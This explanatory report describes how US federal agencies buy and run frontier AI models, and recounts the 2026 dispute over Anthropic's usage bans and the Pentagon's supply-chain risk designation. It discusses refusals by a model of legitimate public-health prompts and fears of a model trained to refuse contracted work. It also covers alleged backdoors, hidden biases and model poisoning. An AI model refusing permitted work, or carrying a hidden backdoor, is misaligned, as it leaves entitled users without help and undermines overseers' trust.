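# How US federal agencies deal with frontier AI companies over model access, procurement and supply-chain designations

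## How do federal agencies buy and run frontier AI models?

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Four of them signed large agreements with the US Department of Defense in 2025: Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok). Federal agencies use these models for tasks ranging from travel forms to intelligence analysis. Agencies also test some models before release, and can legally exclude a supplier as a security risk.

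In 2026 relations between Anthropic and the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) broke down publicly. The department wanted the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not give up its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March the department designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Such a designation is a formal finding that buying from a source endangers government systems, and it lets an agency exclude that source. Anthropic sued over both designations. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) went largely in the company's favor on one. In September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic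 Ban* recounts.

Both courts had to consider what a supplier can still do to a model once the customer has it. That depends on how agencies buy models and where they run them.

### Buyers and routes

The Pentagon has more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors who might use a model. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) sets AI standards for the department and signs agreements with developers. Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, and civilian agencies then order what they need. By early 2026, the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services, the Department of Veterans Affairs and NASA were all using Claude in some form.

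An agency can sign directly with the developer. Claude for Government, a service that Anthropic runs itself, works this way.

An agency can also get the model inside another company's product. The prime contractor, the company that holds the government contract, builds the model into its software. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security customers, through such partner platforms in March 2025. CDAO (2025) described several similar channels that July: an Army workspace for language models that runs on Ask Sage's software, and two of the department's own data platforms with embedded models, Advana and the Maven Smart System.

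Agencies can also get models through cloud providers. In early September 2026, Amazon Web Services made Anthropic's Fable 5.1 available in its US government cloud through Bedrock, its model-hosting service. A week later, Anthropic's head of public sector, Teresa Carlson, confirmed that the model was also available on Claude for Government, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026).

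The last common route is a GSA price agreement. GSA negotiates the price and terms with a developer, and agencies order through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts. This route can overlap with the others because some agreements let an agency order from the developer, a reseller or a cloud marketplace at the same discount.

How an agency buys a model determines who accepts the supplier's terms. An agency that signs with Anthropic agrees to the company's usage policy itself. When the Pentagon used Claude Gov through partner platforms, the partners had agreed to the policy, so the military was working under terms in a contract between two private companies. This arrangement drew little attention until the Pentagon wanted different terms.

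Agencies have well-established ways to stop using a supplier. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, lists them with citations to the federal procurement regulations. An agency may end a contract for convenience when that serves the government's interest, or for cause after a breach. It may order changes within a contract's scope, or negotiate with a prime contractor to remove a subcontractor. It may decline to award a contract to a company it does not consider "responsible", a standard that includes business ethics. In extreme cases it can suspend or debar a company from new contracts, but the company gets advance notice and a formal chance to object. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the Pentagon had milder tools, but these are standard rules, and the company has said throughout that the Pentagon may choose its own vendors.

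### What a supplier needs before it can sell

A company that wants to do classified work needs a facility clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets contractors for the Pentagon, decides whether the company can protect classified information. Employees who handle the material also need personal clearances. Anthropic received Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

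Cloud services for unclassified data come under a separate scheme, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which lets agencies rely on a common security assessment instead of each starting from scratch. Its top level, FedRAMP High, is for the most sensitive unclassified data. The Pentagon adds its own scale of "impact levels". Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, which is unclassified material the government must protect, and Level 6 covers data classified up to Secret. GSA and the Pentagon authorized Claude for FedRAMP High and for Impact Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025.

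Software also needs an authority to operate, an official's approval to run a particular system on a particular network. Getting this approval takes a lot of paperwork. The Pentagon has been piloting AI agents to do part of it, according to Edwards's article *Cameron Stanley* (2026), named after the department's chief digital and AI officer.

These approvals mostly concern the security of companies, staff and computer systems, and do not determine what the customer may use the model for. The Northern District of California gave some weight to the fact that Anthropic obtained its Top Secret clearance while its bans on surveillance and autonomous warfare were in force. The court also found that the Pentagon had not identified any potential supply-chain risk from the company before March 2, 2026.

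### The agreements of 2025

On July 14, 2025, the CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The ceiling is the most the government may spend, so it does not show how much any company earned. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years. The awards were for developing "agentic" workflows, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The office called its approach commercial-first, meaning it would adapt products that companies already sold rather than commission its own. The developers took a similar approach. When xAI announced its award, it also announced that its products were available for government purchase, as Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported.

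Three weeks later, on August 5, 2025, GSA (2025) added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the Multiple Award Schedule. It then announced a series of low-priced offers under OneGov, its program for negotiating as a single customer for the whole government. Josh Gruenbaum, who led GSA's purchasing arm, described the idea as using "the federal wallet" as one point of leverage, in an interview quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform*.

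The prices were nominal. On August 6, GSA announced that each agency could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. On August 12, it offered Claude on similar terms for up to a year to executive agencies, the legislature and the courts. On August 21, it priced Google's Gemini for Government package at $0.47 per agency through 2026. ChatGPT Enterprise had previously been on the schedule at $191 per user a year, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*; at that price, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year.

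At these prices, the offers were in effect trials. When GSA announced their successor in September 2026, it said agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a long acquisition, and it called paying for what they used "the next logical step". The new agreement with OpenAI, due to start on October 1, 2026, and last 27 months, gives agencies 50% off usage-based prices, with no minimum order or platform fee. State, local and tribal governments can use it too. GSA estimates that its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion so far, a figure that presumably depends on what agencies would have bought at the old prices.

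### Two shared platforms

Much of this use now goes through platforms that offer several companies' models. The Pentagon's is GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Officials said then that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow. The dispute over usage terms kept Claude off. ChatGPT and Grok went live only on August 31, 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

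A long time can pass between a model's announcement and its use. The Pentagon announced ChatGPT's arrival on February 9, and MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* described Grok as already on the platform by then. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, mentions months of security testing for ChatGPT between its announcement and use. All three models are approved at Impact Level 5, so staff can use them for sensitive but not classified work. The military version of ChatGPT offers chat, file handling and custom assistants, and the Pentagon expects people to use it for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

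Use has grown quickly. The Pentagon counted a million unique users in the first two months, and in July 2026 Edwards reported 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom AI agents. In September a senior official said that more than 2 million people had used the platform in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The September figure is the most informative, because the earlier ones could include people who logged in once and never came back.

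GSA runs USAi, a platform where civilian agencies can try models from different developers. On February 27, 2026, the day President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, GSA alerted them that USAi would suspend all of the company's models immediately. A shared platform makes it easy to switch between suppliers, but it also lets one office quickly remove a supplier for many agencies.

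### How a model runs on a classified network

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks, its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He named intelligence analysis and modeling and simulation among the uses. The fullest public account of how such a deployment works comes from evidence that Anthropic filed in the Northern District of California. It is one party's evidence, but the government did not rebut it, and the court relied on it.

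Anthropic trains a model and provides it to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, and has no further role in deployment.

The Pentagon and the cloud companies that will host the model then test it. They check its security and separately evaluate its behavior by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its answers with baseline results from models and with people's answers. Anthropic does not carry out or supervise this testing, but it responds to feedback and requests. The model goes into operational use only after the government approves it.

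From then on, Anthropic cannot see the prompts that military users type, and it cannot access, alter or shut down the model. The model does not learn from its users or change by itself. Chatbots seem to improve over time because the developer installs new versions on its own servers, but the developer does not control the servers on a classified network.

According to the same evidence, Anthropic cannot update a Claude model with a small patch that changes a few lines of code, as it could with ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one and must go through the same tests and approval. The supplier therefore has its influence before deployment, through how it trains each version and whether it offers another.

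The Pentagon originally based its case for the designation partly on the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. In a memorandum of March 2, 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during military operations. He also raised the possibility of "drift", in which the model would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government later dropped the claim about manipulation after deployment.

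The remaining risk was in what Anthropic could do before deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates were enough for the D.C. Circuit. On the evidence in the California case, an "update" would be a whole new model that the Pentagon had tested and agreed to install, so a surprise change during an operation is hard to imagine. A fault or bias already present in a version at delivery is a more serious possibility. Michael's memorandum mentioned hidden biases and backdoors, and how worrying these are depends on how well tests can detect them. The California court noted that the government's record did not discuss why testing before deployment would miss them. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings people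 cannot readily inspect, so the concern applies equally to the models the Pentagon kept.

### Limits in the contract and limits in the model

A supplier can restrict its model through contract terms or technical measures. It can train the model to be more likely to refuse certain requests, or add safeguards such as classifiers, which are programs that label a prompt or an answer as harmful and can sometimes block it. It can also monitor use by recording what users do so that someone can review it.

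Claude's commercial and government versions combine these methods differently, according to the court filings in the two cases.

| Type of limit | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions; it may refuse sensitive material | Anthropic trains it to work with classified material that the commercial model may refuse |
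| Safeguards while running | They detect harmful activity in real time and can intervene in some cases | A monitor gives prompts a risk score; it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| Usage policy | Customers agree not to use Claude for a list of purposes | A shorter list, which still included lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |

By January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon's partners allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, among other uses. The two remaining bans were purely contractual. Anthropic could not technically enforce them on the Pentagon's systems or directly see how the military was using the model. If an officer had used Claude Gov for something the policy forbade, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from someone else and then rely on its rights under the contract.

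Technical limits, unlike terms of use, take effect whether or not anyone has agreed to them, and they can interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial model, which refused some of its prompts, as one might expect when a public health agency asks about dangerous diseases. Nobody at the agency had broken a term of use. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission, and the Northern District of California found no evidence that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

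Contractual limits and limits trained into a model can overlap, because a company that believes a use is wrong may both forbid it on paper and train its model to refuse it. The D.C. Circuit gave this possibility great weight. Its majority noted Anthropic's statement that it "encodes restrictions into Claude", in a passage quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority considered it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Anthropic might design a model to refuse national security work that the department believed its contract allowed. The National Law Review reads the decision as treating such training as a way of "manipulating" the product under the statute, whatever the supplier's motive. On that reading, the court's reasoning could apply to other frontier developers, since they all train their models to refuse some requests.

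## What did the Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about, and how did the talks end?

Anthropic's bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans were already in place when the Pentagon began using Claude Gov. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon did not object at the time, to the company's knowledge, and went on to expand its use of the models. The bans became a problem only when the two sides started negotiating a new deployment. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which had the negotiators' emails, gives the best account of those talks in the undisputed facts it set out.

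### The demand for all lawful uses

In September 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon said Anthropic would have to remove every usage restriction. It wanted a clause letting the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. From December 4 to March 4, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails about the bans and drafts of contract language.

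Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare mainly because it did not think Claude could do the job reliably, and a mistake could kill American service members or civilians. This objection could weaken as models improve. When Amodei explained it publicly in February, he spoke of what "today's technology" can safely do.

Reliability played a smaller part in the objection to mass surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but its main argument was that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and a more capable model would make that problem worse.

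In a January 15 email, Amodei presented both limits as a supplier's technical advice. He wrote that they came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. The company also told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", which is a different kind of reason. A customer can test a technical warning and decide to take the risk anyway, but it can do little about a supplier's refusal to take part except buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

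### What the law allows on surveillance

Amodei pointed out to Michael that US law permits some domestic surveillance, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). A contract for all lawful uses would therefore have allowed that surveillance.

American law is strictest when the government intercepts communications or compels a company to hand over records. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) generally requires the government to get an order from a special court before targeting an American for electronic surveillance in an intelligence investigation. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week's worth of a person's location records from a phone company.

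Data brokers sell people's location and browsing data, collected by phone apps and websites, and no general federal statute stops an agency from buying it without a warrant. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for such purchases. The House passed a bill to restrict them in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

The Pentagon's manual for intelligence units, which the attorney general approved, limits how they collect, keep and search information about Americans. But the manual treats information that the public can buy as "publicly available", which units have more freedom to collect. In a report released in 2023, a panel advising the director of national intelligence warned that purchased data now covered nearly everyone, in detail that once required targeted investigation.

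Amodei argued that an AI model could assemble scattered public records into a profile of any citizen, Nolan (2026) reported in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*. An agency with a few hundred analysts can study only a few people closely, however much data it buys, but a language model could do this for millions.

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. If he was right, the ban would have restricted the department very little. But "mass surveillance" has no settled legal definition. Someone who uses the term only for illegal spying will see no need for a separate ban, while Anthropic was mainly worried about surveillance that the law allows.

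### What the law allows on autonomous weapons

No US statute bans autonomous weapons. The law of war applies to them as to any other weapon, so attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. The Pentagon's own policy is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

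Such systems must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, though people often describe it as requiring a human "in the loop". It requires realistic testing and, for many systems, a review by senior officials before development and again before use. Some defensive systems are exempt from that review, including operator-supervised ones that protect bases and ships from sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

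The Pentagon could fairly say that this process already addresses Anthropic's worry about reliability. If Claude cannot choose targets dependably, testing should show it, and the department has strong reason not to field a weapon that kills its own troops. But the directive is the department's own policy, which it can change. According to the RoboRhythms blog post *Amodei's Leaked Memo Was Right and the Apology Was the Mistake*, Amodei wrote in a leaked internal memo that Hegseth could change the human-in-the-loop policy on his own. A contract that permits every lawful use does not protect the supplier against such a change.

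### December and January

On December 4, 2025, the negotiators met and discussed what would happen if the military needed an exception to one of the bans. Michael later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time for authorization.

An exchange about missile attacks, also in December, angered the Pentagon. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports both sides' versions. The Pentagon complained that Amodei had suggested officials would need Anthropic's permission to intercept missiles. A company spokesman called this "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract had allowed missile defense. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an explicit exception for it. The accounts are not entirely incompatible, since Amodei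 could have answered a hypothetical question clumsily in a meeting while the company's drafts allowed missile defense.

The Pentagon's position hardened on January 9, when Hegseth issued an artificial intelligence strategy for the department. In a subsection on "responsible AI", he promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" and instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Officials had already been demanding this of Anthropic in negotiations, but the secretary's written order covered all suppliers, which presumably left Michael less room to make an exception.

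Michael wrote to Amodei that month after weeks of silence, hoping that Anthropic had changed its position. Amodei restated the two limits. Michael replied that they were "just not workable" and offered the company "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web. He also rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. This helps explain why an exception for missile defense did not satisfy him, since he did not want a contract that allowed some kinds of weapons and forbade others.

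Both sides were also arguing in public by then. In a long essay published in January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against democratic governments' abuse of AI, including in surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Newspapers described the negotiations, citing unnamed sources, and on February 12 Amodei discussed the same subjects with the *New York Times*. In their emails, Amodei and Michael both complained about the "noise".

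### The Pentagon's case

Michael argued that the government, not individual companies, should have the final say over how the military uses the technology, according to a person familiar with the talks quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, made a similar argument in an April post quoted by MeriTalk. He wrote that the military needs full access to any model it builds into its sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the department.

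The Pentagon's supporters can argue that limits on military AI should come from officials who are accountable to the public. Voters choose the president and Congress, and Congress can forbid a use of AI or refuse to pay for it, while nobody outside Anthropic chooses its chief executive. On this view, if the law on purchased data is too weak, Congress should change it for every agency and supplier, and a company that writes stricter rules into its contracts is making a decision that Congress has so far declined to make. Anthropic answered that it claimed no authority over military decisions, and that it was selling a product on certain terms and the Pentagon was free to buy another.

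The department also argued that it could not seek a supplier's consent during an operation. The missile exchange is the obvious example, but the point holds even if Anthropic's drafts did allow missile defense, because nobody can list every emergency in advance and it is unclear exactly what a phrase such as "lethal autonomous warfare" covers. For example, a commander might use Claude to rank incoming drones while a human approves the response in batches of fifty. The two sides never settled who would decide whether the contract allowed such a use. If the commander decided, Anthropic's ban would be only as strong as the military's reading of it, but if Anthropic did, the commander might have to wait for an answer.

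The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute argues that depending on a supplier for a critical technology can create an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage, because the supplier can withhold the technology, alter it or attach conditions to it. This risk is more plausible than deliberate sabotage. Anthropic could not switch off a model on a classified network, but it could decline to supply the next version, and the military would then have to keep using an aging model or replace it.

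Michael went further in a podcast interview in March. He worried that a developer could "poison the model" to make it useless to the military, Fortune (2026) reported. He also thought Claude might have a "policy bias" from Anthropic's culture and from its "constitution", the document of principles the company uses in training. So he did not want the defense contractor Lockheed Martin to design weapons with it, though he had no objection to Boeing using it for commercial jets, according to Semafor. A bias of this kind could affect work that neither ban covered, and no change to the contract would remove it, including the change the Pentagon had been asking for, which was to allow all lawful uses.

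### The meeting of February 24

On February 24, Amodei met Hegseth in Washington. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, also attended, and in court the government did not dispute her account of the meeting.

Hegseth began by praising Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said he would love to work with Anthropic and that its concerns were understandable. He also said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. According to Heck, he did not say that Claude was unsafe or could be compromised. Amodei repeated that the military could use Claude to automate missile defense, Semafor reported.

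Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon or any other agency. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions.

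The Pentagon's two threats were hard to reconcile. Designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk would require a finding that its products endangered military systems, while compelling it to supply Claude would treat the same products as essential to national security. Both threats make more sense as pressure on Anthropic to sign. A product could be both essential and dangerous, and a government could urgently want to control it, but forcing a distrusted supplier to provide more of it would be an odd way to reduce the risk of sabotage.

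### Refusal and the last day of bargaining

The Pentagon then made what it called its best and final offer. Anthropic rejected it on February 26, saying that "legalese" in the new language would let the department disregard the safeguards at will, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). In a public statement, Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose its suppliers. He said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation but could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

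Parnell had already written that the department would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. Michael now called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex" who wanted personal control of the military. The change of tone was abrupt, because the two men's emails had been courteous throughout.

The Pentagon and Anthropic kept bargaining on Friday. The Decoder, drawing on reports in the *New York Times* and *The Atlantic*, says the Pentagon agreed to remove some of the wording Anthropic had objected to. By the afternoon, the remaining dispute was about bulk data on American citizens. Michael wanted permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data, including locations and browsing histories. *The Atlantic* also listed questions typed into chatbots, Google searches and credit card transactions, which an agency could cross-reference. Anthropic countered by offering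 to let the National Security Agency use its technology on classified material collected under FISA.

That offer shows that Anthropic was willing to help with intelligence gathered under a statute with a special court, but not with purchased data that has no comparable oversight. Amodei's leaked memo supports this account. According to RoboRhythms, he wrote that the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to delete a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data", and that he found the request "very suspicious" because it matched the use that worried the company most. The evidence on this final exchange comes from press reports and one of the participants. If it is accurate, the two sides had come close to agreement on weapons but still had a practical disagreement about surveillance.

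### The posts of February 27

At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. But the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and said it was trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out, although Amodei had been offering that help for weeks.

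A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the decision was final. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, which on its face included business unrelated to defense. He still required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

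The six months made practical sense. The United States was at war with Iran by early March, and Fortune reported that the military was using Claude to help identify potential targets. Removing Claude overnight could have disrupted operations. But the Pentagon was therefore relying on Claude in combat while calling Anthropic a threat to military systems.

### The Michael memorandum

The formal paperwork came after the announcement. On March 2, Michael completed a four-page risk analysis. On March 3, the under secretary for acquisition and the department's chief information officer jointly recommended a designation from that analysis, and Hegseth signed it. Anthropic did not see the memorandum until March 19, after it had sued.

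Michael therefore both led the Pentagon's negotiations and wrote its case that Anthropic was dangerous. He may also have had a financial conflict of interest. The Next Web, citing *The Guardian* and ProPublica, noted that disclosures showed he had held stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors for Pentagon work. This doesn't make his claims wrong, but he was not a disinterested security official when he wrote the memorandum.

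The Pentagon's technical claims were about sabotage, drift, and hidden biases or backdoors. Anthropic denied having any access to a deployed model and pointed out that the Pentagon had never raised the possibility of technical sabotage in months of talks.

In the rest of the memorandum, Michael described a risk that grew during the negotiations. He wrote that it began when Anthropic insisted on terms that would constrain the department more than the law does, and he called these terms an attempt to gain an "operational veto". Anthropic answered that a contract term it could not enforce was not a veto, and that the Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions for more than a year. Amodei had told the department that he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed an operation.

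According to the memorandum, the risk increased when Anthropic asked for an approval role in the "operational decision chain". Anthropic denied ever asking for one. Michael later explained that he meant the December 4 conversation about calling the company for an exception. By his account, Anthropic was describing how the military might get permission for something the contract otherwise forbade, not asking to approve ordinary operations. The difference might not matter much to an officer who urgently needed an exception, but the memorandum made the demand sound much broader than it was.

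Michael also wrote that Anthropic had used the talks for its own public relations and had become increasingly hostile in the press. Anthropic said it had been defending itself against public attacks from the department, whose officials were also speaking publicly. It is hard to see how giving interviews makes a company more likely to corrupt its software, though a customer may reasonably be annoyed to read about a private negotiation in the newspaper. Anthropic argued that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms and done its damage in secret.

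The memorandum also said that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. Michael concluded that a manageable business negotiation had become an unacceptable threat to national security.

In court, the government defended this reasoning by citing both security and the terms of use. The Pentagon said that Anthropic's access to its warfighting infrastructure would introduce "unacceptable risk" into its supply chains, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. In a filing quoted in Bloomberg's *Trump Officials Fire Back at Anthropic Over AI Tool Ban* (2026), the Justice Department wrote that the company's terms of service had become "unacceptable to the Executive Branch" for national security reasons.

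### The two incidents

The government cited two events as evidence that its fears had some basis in experience.

The government's briefs repeatedly cited the trouble the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had in 2025 with refused prompts. Amodei had mentioned the problem to Michael during the talks and called it "almost resolved". It is weak evidence about the Pentagon, because the Pentagon was not using the commercial model.

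The second incident followed the US raid in early January that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked Palantir, a defense software company that works with the Pentagon, whether the operation had used Anthropic's AI. Fortune reported that Michael, recalling his reaction on the podcast, wondered "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next fight and left American forces at risk. He took his concern to Hegseth. Both the Pentagon and Palantir saw the question as a possible threat to their access.

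Anthropic called the inquiry routine. In court, Michael attributed it to an unnamed executive who had spoken to a supplier of operational software. The government's record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's performance, the ethics or legality of the raid, or something else. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop Claude's use in the raid. Before the designation, Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and Michael wrote in his own memorandum that the existing contract clearly permitted it.

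A company that cannot see how the military uses its model has an ordinary reason to ask, especially if it has promised to restrict certain uses. To the Pentagon, the same question could suggest that a supplier was checking up on a secret operation and might complain next time. The incident explains why Michael was alarmed, but the only evidence it provides of an attempt to interfere is one question from an executive.

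### March 4 and 5

The negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the designation. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei to say he had reviewed Anthropic's latest draft with his lawyers. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. He appears to have attached new contract language.

Later that day Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth, dated March 3, designating it a supply-chain risk. One used Section 3252, the Pentagon's own power to exclude suppliers, and the other used Section 4713, which gives agency heads across the government a similar power. Michael had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat on Monday and nearly agreed to a contract with it on Wednesday. He may have thought a contract would solve the problem, since his memorandum said the risk had started with Anthropic's terms. But a contract would not have removed the hidden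 biases and backdoors he had also warned about.

Also on March 4, the news site The Information published an internal memo that Amodei had written on February 27, after OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. He dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater" and told staff that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the administration was furious and that the leak encouraged officials to go through with the designation. Hegseth had signed the determination the day before the article appeared, so the leak cannot have caused the original decision, but it could have affected whether officials delivered the letters or kept negotiating.

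On March 5, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that Amodei had resumed talks. Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had received the designation, called recent conversations with the department productive and apologized for the tone of his memo. Michael then posted that there was no active negotiation (Nolan, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, 2026). Anthropic still planned to sue (Axios, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump*, 2026), and on March 9 it filed cases in California and Washington.

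## What is a supply-chain risk designation, and whom can it bind?

Hegseth sent Anthropic two letters because two statutes allow the Pentagon to exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk. Section 3252 protects the military's most sensitive computer systems and requires few procedural steps. Section 4713 covers almost any information technology an agency buys, but the agency must normally hear from the supplier before acting.

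Both are procurement powers that let the secretary keep a supplier (a "source" in the statutes) out of certain contracts and tell other contractors not to subcontract to it. A designation carries no fine, and it differs from Treasury sanctions, which can forbid Americans to deal with a foreign company at all.

### Why Congress passed the two laws

Congress passed what is now Section 3252 in 2010. The information technology industry had become global, and a Senate report quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California warned that suppliers could introduce malicious code and other defects into military systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for using the law described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

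The procedure was stricter until December 2024. The secretary needed a joint recommendation from the department's acquisition chief and its chief information officer, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Congress then replaced this requirement with a duty to consult "procurement or other relevant officials", according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*. In 2026, the Pentagon's regulations still called for the intelligence assessment.

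Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Anthropic showed from the Senate report on the bill that Congress had particular companies in mind. One was Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company whose software might have given the Russian government a way into federal computers. The others were Huawei and ZTE, Chinese telecommunications companies whose equipment the Chinese government had used for "nefarious purposes", according to the report. The power under section 4713 expires at the end of 2033.

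Both laws grew out of worries about foreign governments, but neither law's definition of the risk mentions foreign suppliers. Section 4713 even forbids agencies from excluding an otherwise qualified company solely because it is foreign-owned.

Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) write in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that no domestic company is known to have been designated under either law before Anthropic. The public record may be incomplete because the Pentagon does not have to disclose whom it excludes under Section 3252, according to Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean*.

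### What counts as a risk, and to which systems

The table lists the main differences, based on the text of Section 3252 and of Section 4713 in the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The secretaries of defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
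| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| What the law protects | National security systems and the technology bought for them | Information technology in general, including software and all cloud services |
| Notice to the supplier | None required | Notice and 30 days to respond, except in urgent cases |
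| Court review | An ordinary lawsuit in a district court | A petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |

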